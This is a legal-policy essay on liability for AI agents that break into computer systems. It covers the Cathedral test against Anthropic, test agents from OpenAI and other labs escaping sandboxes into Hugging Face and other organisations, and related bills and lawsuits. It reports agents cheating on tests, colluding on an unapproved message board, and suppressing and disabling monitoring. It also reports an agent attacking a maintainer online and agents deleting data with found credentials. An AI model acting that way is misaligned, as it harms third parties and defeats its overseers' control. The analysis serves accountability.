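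Anthropic's bug bounty excludes reports about what its models say, including "jailbreaks", the prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Anthropic asks people to email those reports to a separate address. It also runs bounty programmes for its classifiers, which filter its models' inputs and outputs. In the bug bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to sue over research "in accordance with this Policy", so a person who tests jailbreaks without joining one of the classifier programmes cannot be certain that the promise covers her.

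### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 an American start-up named Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts, and workplace chat messages on Slack about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral said it had worked under Anthropic's disclosure programme.

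Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of business systems, but said that they had not touched customers' conversations, source code or model parameters. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the *Washington Post* its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that "we shut off their access the same day". Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* notes that the 12-hour figure also leaves out several days in which, by Anthropic's account, Cathedral had tried and failed to break into Anthropic's own software.

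Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, not fully following the bounty rules, and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Post*'s reporting. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

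Much counts in Cathedral's favor. It picked a company that invited outside testing, reported what it found, and told the suppliers whose software was at fault. It had a product to sell and much to gain from a famous target, but most professional testers are paid and their motives are seldom pure. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft report for the *Post*. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

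It is less clear that Cathedral stayed within the rules. Under the bounty policy of May 2026, testers were supposed to avoid reading stored messages and to stop once they had proved the flaw. One salary record, or the names of a few Slack channels, would have proved most of the point. A tester may need to open something to show that a weak sales tool leads to a more sensitive system, but transcripts, job offers and conversations together look like more than the minimum. Agents make this harder to control because they may open dozens of files while looking for a way further in. Someone who sends agents into a stranger's systems should limit in advance what the agents can open and copy.

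The accusation of incomplete disclosure is more serious, if true. A full list of what the agents did lets the owner check each step and finish the investigation. If the owner finds a login missing from the list, other actions may be missing too, so the owner has to search everything.

Another problem is that Anthropic could invite people to test its own computers but not its suppliers'. HackerOne's AI safe harbour states that an organisation adopting it cannot authorise research on other companies' systems or bind those companies to its promise. If Cathedral's agents attacked a supplier's server, they may have had no permission to do so, whatever Anthropic had allowed. The two testers in the Iowa courthouse had the same problem. Anthropic's own principles for finding flaws in other companies' closed-source software cover only research it is authorised to do.

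Other researchers avoided these problems in the same autumn. The security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on an Anthropic standard that lets AI assistants use other programs. According to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), the firm worked in controlled experiments and did not report any breach of Anthropic's own systems. It publicised five flaws that had fixes and reported the others privately, although many of those still had no fix. But nobody could have learned from controlled experiments how Anthropic's suppliers, settings and passwords fitted together, because that required testing Anthropic itself.

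Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that in September researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI's systems as part of a bug-hunting programme. Such programmes can therefore cover real intrusions with AI. But when the two sides disagree afterwards, the system's owner often decides whether the tester followed the rules. Anthropic, for example, accused Cathedral of breaking rules that Anthropic had written, and its bounty policy made Anthropic the sole judge. An independent panel of experienced testers with access to both sides' logs could settle such disputes more fairly.

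### Extortion and careless intrusion

Most of the schemes require more than a claim of good faith, which criminals could abuse. They set conditions on conduct, which investigators can check more easily than motives. Portugal's rules would require a blackmailer to report the flaw at once, take no payment for silence and delete the data, leaving nothing to sell. Anthropic's policy requires reports to be unconditional, and HackerOne excludes research done for extortion.

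A thief who is caught might claim that he was about to report the vulnerability. Belgium's 24-hour deadline rules out this excuse in most cases, because an intruder caught after three weeks without sending a notice cannot use it. One caught on the first evening could still lie, and investigators would have to look at what he had copied and whether he had tried to hide.

The conditions also exclude much careless work. Someone who floods a hospital's network to see whether it fails does not qualify for protection in Portugal, and in the United States would struggle to show that the test was designed to avoid harm. The usual bans on phishing and on attacking other people's accounts make it harder for researchers to test common ways for criminals to get in. But these tests affect employees and customers who never agreed to them, so it seems fair to require the owner's express permission.

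Strict conditions can also deny protection to honest people. Pfefferkorn warns that a statutory safe harbour can easily become too intricate for well-meaning researchers to follow or lax enough for criminals to abuse. In Belgium, a student who finds a flaw on a Friday night and reports it on Monday has missed the deadline for the first notice. A better statute would excuse a short delay that did no harm but keep firm deadlines for people who have copied personal data.

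Pfefferkorn would instead change the CFAA's rules on private lawsuits. Under her proposal, a company could no longer sue based only on the cost of repairing a flaw, and a company that sued without a large enough loss could have to pay the researcher's legal fees. A company that spent $30,000 rewriting its login page after a researcher reported a flaw would have no case, but one whose database a clumsy tester had wiped could still recover its costs. Researchers would not have to meet a list of conditions, and the possibility that the company would pay their legal fees would help them find a lawyer when they received a legal threat.

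The proposal would leave criminal charges and most contract claims as they are. It would also do little for people who mean no harm but are not doing research, and the safe harbours leave them out too. The student who guessed a password to read the library's rota would still face a lawsuit, because the library spent its $6,000 investigating what he had done, not repairing a flaw.

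## Agents that break in without being told to, and who answers for them

A safe harbour protects someone who chose to test a particular system. In 2026, AI agents that several companies were testing broke into systems that nobody had chosen to test. The owners of those systems had to find out what the intruder had read and copied, as after any break-in, but no person had decided to break in, so nobody could explain why it was done.

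### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. Its staff wanted the models to attack only inside a sandbox, a test environment closed off from the internet. Agents running on those models left the sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, points out that nobody had told the agents to leave the sandbox or break into another company's servers.

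About 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that they were among some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had been exchanging messages on an unapproved message board. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were after the answers to the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored it. On either account, the agents were cheating on a test, and their goal had nothing to do with Hugging Face's customers.

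Hugging Face said the agents had got into five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, which seems to mean its own customers' data.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Until then, Hugging Face presumably had to treat the attack as the work of criminals, which makes responding more expensive.

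### Incidents that surfaced later

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and disclosed on 30 July that its models had also got out and had entered the systems of three organisations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes these as production systems, meaning that the organisations were using them for real work. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), Anthropic had told the models in some of the tests that everything around them was a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the outside world, and they treated real companies as part of the exercise.

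If a film director tells an actor that a real bank is a set and its guard an extra, and the actor walks out with the money, few people would call the actor a thief. They would ask why the director sent him to the wrong building. Anthropic made that kind of mistake, which is easier to forgive than failing to notice hundreds of agents attacking another company for more than two days, but the three organisations still had intruders in their systems.

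Other disclosures followed. Meta blamed a misconfiguration for an incident in which one of its models reached the internet during a test and hacked another company. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) cites a September *Wall Street Journal* report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own incident report on 4 August. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, compared that report with the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures and warned against lumping them together, because the causes differed and so would the fixes. It also noted that all three incidents happened in tests with reduced safeguards or permissive settings, not in ordinary commercial use.

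*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers, and that OpenAI disclosed this only after outside researchers uncovered it. It puts Anthropic's count at four incidents by late September.

At the end of September OpenAI said that its models had also accessed Australian government systems. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) identifies the target as a government health website. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, the California Attorney General blames the company's testing and development for attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. If people's medical details were in those databases, this intrusion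 may be more serious than the one at Hugging Face, even if nobody ever misuses a record, because a patient cannot change a diagnosis the way a company changes a password.

### Accidents with private users' agents

Private users have far less equipment than these companies for watching an agent, and some of them hardly watch at all.

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting program Matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent because the project wanted a person who understood each change to vouch for it. The agent then looked up Shambaugh's work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. About a week later the agent's operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. The operator had not told the agent to attack anyone and had not read the post before the agent published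 it, but had supervised the agent very little and given it a written personality that included strong opinions and a refusal to back down.

This agent used public information and its own website and did not break into anything, so hacking law does not apply, although defamation law might. But Shambaugh would have had to know whom to sue, and he still did not know after the operator came forward, because the operator did so anonymously.

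Operators are much more open about accidents in which they are the main victims. The same month, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how an agent had started deleting her email although she had told it to wait for her approval. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She said the agent had lost the instruction when it condensed the record of its earlier work. In April, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-hire firms, wrote that a coding agent had deleted his company's live database and its backups within seconds. The agent had used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task.

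Crane's accident most closely resembles the break-ins at the big laboratories. The agent met an obstacle, found a credential created for another purpose, and used it. The credential happened to belong to his own company's account. If it had belonged to a supplier, the same act would have been an intrusion into the supplier's system, and Crane would have known no more about it beforehand.

### The difference from Morris

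Robert Morris also lost control of a program that others then had to clean up after. But he wrote his worm to enter other people's machines, and he misjudged how fast it would multiply. The Second Circuit required prosecutors to prove only that he meant to get into them. Even that would be hard to prove against OpenAI, because its staff meant the agents to break into test machines that OpenAI was entitled to attack.

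Under the criminal law rule of transferred intent, a man who shoots at one neighbour and kills another is guilty of murder, because he intended to kill a person and did. The rule does not help when an agent breaks in without being told to, just as it does not apply to a man who fires at a paper target on a shooting range and hits a passer-by. He had no murderous intent to transfer, though he may be guilty of a lesser crime if he never checked what was behind the target.

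Morris would have been in OpenAI's position if he had released the worm in a laboratory of his own computers and overlooked a cable connecting them to the internet. People would then have asked why he had not looked for cables and whether a worm that dangerous belonged in a laboratory he had not checked. They would have spent little time on what he meant to do to other people's machines.

Techdirt adds that the 2026 incidents did little damage compared with the worm. That is a good reason for prosecutors not to bring charges, but it does not explain the gap in the law. Even if the agents had crashed a hospital's computers, the staff who ran the July test would not have intended the break-in.

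### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Under the Justice Department's policy on CFAA cases, a prosecutor must be ready to show that the defendant was "aware of the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized" when he acted. A student who logs in with a stolen password easily meets this test, even if he has never heard of the CFAA, because he knows whose password it is.

It is hard to say who at OpenAI that defendant would be. The engineers who started the test did not know that agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, and by OpenAI's account nobody at the company knew until Hugging Face told them. The agents' records might show that they had identified the credentials as stolen, but no court has decided whether what an AI agent works out counts as its company's knowledge.

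American courts hold a company criminally responsible for a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the long published reports on OpenAI's incidents, they would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's own confession (quoted in Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

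Ohm's exercise of replacing the agent with an employee shows how serious the conduct was, and why it seems odd that a company should answer for a rogue employee but not for 700 rogue agents. But it doesn't establish liability under present law, because a prosecutor would have to prove that a person knew the access was unauthorised, and the exercise adds such a person where there was none. It also gives a different result for Anthropic, because an employee whose manager had told him that every computer in front of him was a simulation would have a good defence.

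Ohm himself seems to accept the limit. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he said at the same hearing that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could restrict the use of hacking laws. He put more hope in civil law, including state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices.

Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA for a charge. Bailey helped write the policies that moved the department away from prosecuting good-faith researchers, which may incline him towards restraint, but Kiran Raj, another former senior Justice Department official, reads the law similarly. In Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Raj calls it a "pretty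 big stretch" to say that any of these companies were trying to break in. Bailey also doubted that Congress could fix the problem just by adding AI agents to the CFAA, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, was more open to prosecution. He told Tucker that prosecutors have statutes they could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and that if an agent did substantial damage, they would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. The CFAA's own recklessness offence fits such a company poorly, because it covers only recklessness about the damage an intrusion causes, and the company was reckless about whether its agents would intrude.

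Nobody had filed criminal charges by mid-October, according to Mills. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models in order to commit a crime, which would exclude every company described above. TechCrunch, as quoted by Techdirt, suggested that the Justice Department might be more willing to bring charges if a Chinese company had run the agents. Nobody can test that, but the worry is fair because the law's reach depends on what prosecutors decide to attempt.

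### Whether repetition creates knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it had not known its agents might behave like this. After the second, third or fourth incident, he argued, a further break-in is at the very least "knowing". He conceded that applying the CFAA to agents could still be complicated.

The problem with this argument is that knowing an agent may break in somewhere is different from knowing that it is breaking in now. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests a year and an agent escapes in one test out of 500. The company can expect about 20 escapes a year and be practically certain of at least one. But in any particular test, there is a 99.8% chance that the agent will stay inside. A delivery company with several thousand vans is just as certain that one of them will injure somebody this year,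 and nobody accuses its managers of knowingly injuring the victim.

Kajunju's argument is stronger if the company repeats the same mistake. If staff learn that a certain test environment has a way out and then run the same models in it again, they can be close to certain that the models will break out in the next test. His argument also works better for recklessness and negligence, which depend on risk. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* says that the more often agents break out, the easier it becomes for a victim suing for negligence to argue that the harm was foreseeable.

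A knowledge requirement also rewards companies for not checking what their agents do. Suppose two companies' agents have broken into the same number of outside systems, but only one company reads its logs and discovers the break-ins. By Kajunju's reasoning, that company is more exposed to a criminal charge, though it is also the only one that can warn anybody. American courts limit this advantage by treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge, but only if the accused believed a fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A company that merely has too few people watching its agents does not meet that test.

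Agents can also hide their actions from their operators. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the account of California's lawsuit in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. An operator in that position may monitor its agents carefully and still miss what they do, so what its staff knew is a poor guide to how careful they were.

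### Who "accesses" a computer: *Amazon v. Perplexity*

On 4 August, five days after Anthropic's disclosure, a federal appeals court ruled in a milder case involving an AI agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user, for example by finding a product on Amazon and ordering it through the user's own account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site and tried to block it. Perplexity carried on, and the assistant did not identify itself to Amazon's servers in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar Californian statute.

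In March 2026 a trial judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site with a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the case is decided. According to JOLT Digest, a student-edited law publication at Harvard, the judge relied on an earlier case about access to a social network. The judge reasoned that the customer could let Perplexity use her account, but only Amazon could let it use Amazon's computers, and Amazon had withdrawn its permission.

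A CFAA claim requires that the defendant accessed a computer and did so without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on the first requirement, so it did not need to decide whose permission counted. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the judges' holding that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" when she gave the assistant a task there. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) reprints a passage in which they describe how the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The judges concluded that the assistant could not operate wholly independently, since it relied on the user's direction as well as on Perplexity's instructions.

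The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and they sent the case back to the trial court (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Ropes & Gray stresses in *Tool or Intruder* (2026) that the holding depends on the facts presented. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which powerful agents may enter their systems. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

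The judges seem right about shopping. EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. A customer who logs in with her own password to buy toilet paper is not an intruder, and it would be strange to treat the browser's maker as one. Amazon has a legitimate complaint that the assistant did not identify itself, because a site owner who cannot tell agents from people cannot set different rules for them. But Amazon can pursue that complaint through contracts and technical blocks, without using a statute that also carries prison sentences.

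The ruling is much harder to apply to an agent that picks its own target. The Perplexity customer had named Amazon, but nobody at OpenAI had named Hugging Face. If the person who accesses a computer is the one who directed the agent there, there was no such person in July. If it is whoever set the agent to work, it was OpenAI, which was both developer and operator and so could not attribute the access to a customer. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) also notes that the result might differ where an operator's own computers connect directly to the site, as when a company runs agents on its own servers. So OpenAI could not count on the protection that Perplexity received, though it would still have the defence that it did not know.

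Private users may fare worst. If a man asks a rented agent to find him a cheap flight, and it gets into a travel company's staff system with a password it found online, the developer can argue after *Amazon v. Perplexity* that the customer did the accessing. The customer can truthfully answer that he didn't know about it. Both would probably escape liability under the CFAA. That is the right result for the customer but perhaps not for the developer, who had far more chance to notice that the agent used any password it came across.

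### California's lawsuit

Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI, according to *Media Monitor*. In most of the older prosecutions the system's owner made the complaint, but here state attorneys general took up the matter. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation in August. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

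Bonta brought two claims, neither under hacking law. One was under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other was for public nuisance, which means interfering with a right that a whole community or many people share. Neither claim requires anyone to have known that agents were inside Hugging Face.

In the complaint, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could behave destructively and deceptively, left out or removed the safeguards it puts in its public products, and tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had got out and were misusing other people's resources, and that it was meanwhile assuring the public that it tested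 its models in secure sandboxes and monitored them closely. The complaint also describes a swarm of agents that obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation by answering subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. The total may include incidents without a break-in, because an agent can escape its operator's control without entering anyone else's computer. It would be more useful to know how many of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents had an outside victim, and whether OpenAI told those victims privately.

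Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the Hugging Face incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He added that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

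He has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed break-ins of their own. But this may not help much as a legal defence. If every laboratory has the problem, a careful laboratory should have expected it, which is what Bonta needs to show. His reply is stronger for the period before July, when the companies had not yet told one another or the public about agents breaking out. Even then, if OpenAI's staff knew in May that agents had taken over a German wiki, they had a clear warning two months before the Hugging Face incident. If they did not know, their monitoring may have been at fault.

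The claim about misleading statements looks stronger. It depends on comparing what OpenAI said about its sandboxes and monitoring with what it was doing, and much of the evidence is in OpenAI's own reports. The nuisance claim is harder to make. California courts have used the doctrine to make former lead paint manufacturers help pay to deal with the paint in people's homes, but that paint was already in a very large number of houses. Bonta has to persuade a judge that tests known to have reached a limited number of systems endanger everyone who relies on the internet. He can argue that the danger is the next escape, and the growing list of incidents supports that argument.

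He is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he calls unlawful, remove the danger, give up any profits from those practices, return improperly obtained money, and pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. It would be $400,000, a trivial amount for a company of OpenAI's size, if each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two defendants. It would be $2.5 billion if OpenAI had misled a million customers and each customer counted once against a single defendant.

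## Liability rules for people who run agents

California sued a company that had built the agents it was running, but most people who run agents rent or download them and know little about how they work. Suppose a hobbyist asks an agent to compile a public list of clinics in her state that offer evening appointments. The agent finds a staff password in a training document that one clinic has left online, logs in and opens some patients' appointment pages. Within an hour, she reads the log and stops the agent. Nobody misuses the records, but the clinic pays a security firm $40,000 to confirm this.

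Under present American law the clinic would probably bear the cost. The hobbyist did not intend the access, so she probably committed no crime under the CFAA, and the Act lets the clinic sue only someone who has violated it. The clinic's costs are eight times the $5,000 minimum, but it cannot sue under the Act without a violation. If she had noticed the login and let the agent carry on reading, she could have faced both a charge and a lawsuit.

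### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the CFAA to people who run or build agents. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, while LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they planned to introduce it.

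The bill has separate tests for operators and developers, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. The report describes the operator's test as knowing that the agent will "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss. The test is presumably whether the operator, not the agent, was reckless, since Roll Call reported that Hawley wanted users to be liable for reckless deployment.

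A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, and it had not put in reasonable safeguards against hacking. The first condition excludes very few products, because almost any agent that can write code and use a command line can also break into a badly protected system. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

Both tests apply to criminal as well as civil liability. "Should have known" is the wording of a negligence standard, so a developer could face a criminal charge for carelessness, while an operator would have to be reckless.

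Neither 葉 nor LaCasse mentions an exception for research. An exception would matter more under the bill than under the current CFAA, because state attorneys general could also prosecute, and the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research does not bind them. A researcher who removes an agent's safeguards to see what it can do would have to argue that a sealed test environment is a reasonable safeguard. A court should accept that argument, but it would be better to write it into the bill.

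The hobbyist's liability would depend on what she knew. If she had seen the agent use a stray password the week before, she would have a weak defense. If she had only clicked past a page of warnings, a prosecutor might claim that she knew the risk, but jurors might disagree, since people often skip such warnings. The clinic would have a stronger claim against the developer than against her, especially if the agent had no rule against using passwords its user had not supplied.

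Hawley argues that agents are products, and that anyone who recklessly makes one should be liable if it crashes an emergency room's systems. Most Republicans on his subcommittee focused instead on competition with China. The White House had just obtained a safety commitment from AI executives, which President Trump called "morally binding" but which nobody can sue over.

### Two bills from the House

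Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, publish guidance on controlling agents. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026) lists topics for the guidance, including an inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems, proof of who built and operates each one, live monitoring, and the power to cut off an agent's access. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) also mentions tamper-proof logs. NIST would have a year to write the guidance, which would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to follow it.

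The bill's backers include the network security companies Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which stand to sell products that do these things. This explains some of the enthusiasm for the bill, but it is no reason to reject it.

The bill would not make anyone pay the clinic, but it might affect a lawsuit, because courts often look at published standards when they decide what a careful person would have done. An operator who had ignored a NIST recommendation to log an agent's actions would have to explain why. Verified identities would also let the clinic find out whose agent had logged in, which it may otherwise never learn.

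Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The clinic is a third party because it never bought the agent or agreed to its terms, so its claim under the act would be against the developer rather than the hobbyist.

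### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley had already joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in 2025 to introduce the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which treats AI systems as products. Its sponsors were thinking mainly of chatbots that had harmed teenagers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley introduce bill allowing victims to sue AI companies* includes statements of support from the child-safety group Fairplay and from Linda Lipsen, head of the trial lawyers' association, whose members would bring the lawsuits.

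Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable for a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". Someone who claims careless design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For the hobbyist's agent, an obvious alternative is an agent that stops and asks before using a password it has found. The developer could not easily argue that it never designed the agent to use stray passwords, because the bill's definition of design includes unexpected skills and behaviours.

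Under the bill, the hobbyist is a "deployer", a term that covers anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. A deployer is liable if she substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it, and the hobbyist did neither. If the clinic sued her along with a solvent developer within the court's jurisdiction, the judge would have to dismiss her from the case on request.

If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. The hobbyist could then face strict liability for a defect she could not have found. She could claim the money back from the developer, but not if it is bankrupt and has no money left. The rule suits a hospital chain that buys a foreign product, because the chain can check its supplier's finances and insist on insurance. It is harsh on someone who downloaded a free agent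 from a developer she cannot trace.

The bill also has a gap in who may sue. It allows suits by the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. It defines "person" to include companies, so "individual" probably does not include them, and a clinic that is a company could not sue, even though the section on developers is headed "harm to business or consumer". Patients could sue for serious anguish, but the $40,000 loss is the clinic's.

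### Ordinary negligence

Lawmakers could also pass no new law and leave such cases to ordinary negligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, though experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects fights over who pays. The policy writer Dean Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, drafted a statute meant to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way of governing AI, along with a three-year pause intended to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

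The clinic would have to show that the hobbyist or the developer caused its loss by failing to take reasonable care. A jury could also assign some of the fault to the clinic for leaving a password online. If the clinic's share were a quarter, the award would usually fall to $30,000.

The bigger obstacle is that the clinic's loss, an investigator's invoice, is purely financial. American courts generally refuse to compensate such losses in a negligence case when nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. They worry that one careless act could produce claims without limit, for example from every shop that lost trade because of a blocked bridge. In many states the clinic would probably recover nothing, however careless the hobbyist had been, although exceptions vary. An older claim for interfering with someone's property would not help much either. In 2003 the California Supreme Court rejected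 such a claim by Intel over a former employee's mass emails, because they had neither damaged nor impaired its computers.

Some scholars would apply to AI agents the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that the employer is liable only if the employee has committed a wrong. An agent has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it cannot commit one. A court could pretend the agent was a person and ask whether that person would have been at fault, but LawAI thinks this hides real differences between people and AI systems, and prefers to give agents duties of their own. A simpler solution, which would need no theory of what agents are, would be a statute that makes operators or developers liable for an agent's intrusion if a person who did the same thing would have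 been liable.

### Strict liability with insurance

Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who testified to Hawley's subcommittee, proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack, and imposing strict liability for serious injuries or deaths from such attacks. A draft Senate bill of March 2026 would also allow strict liability claims against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*. Ohm's limit on strict liability is sensible because serious injury and death are the harms victims are least able to bear, but it leaves out the clinic.

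Strict liability for individuals makes little sense without insurance, since few hobbyists could pay for a $40,000 accident. If one user in 5,000 has such an accident each year, the expected cost is $8 a user, and an insurer might charge $12. It could charge less for agents that ask before logging in anywhere, which would reward users for choosing safer products. A developer could include the insurance in the subscription.

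In 2020 the European Parliament set out the most detailed scheme of this kind, in a resolution that did not become law. Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Their liability would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for most other harm, because insurers can price capped liability more easily than unlimited liability. Other operators would be liable only if they were at fault, but they would have to prove they were not by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and kept it up to date.

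Agents are also hard to insure, because insurers have long records of car crashes but almost none of agents breaking into clinics, and a single flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of accidents in one week. An insurer that expects many claims at once will charge more than the average loss or refuse to cover the risk. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that some harms from AI could be too large for any insurer to cover, and that courts should impose extra damages in smaller cases where a much worse outcome was narrowly avoided. Such damages would give a laboratory a reason to guard against disasters it could never pay for, but it would be absurd to impose them on the hobbyist.

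### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a manufacturer refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that appear after the sale if they control the software's updates, as most developers of agents do.

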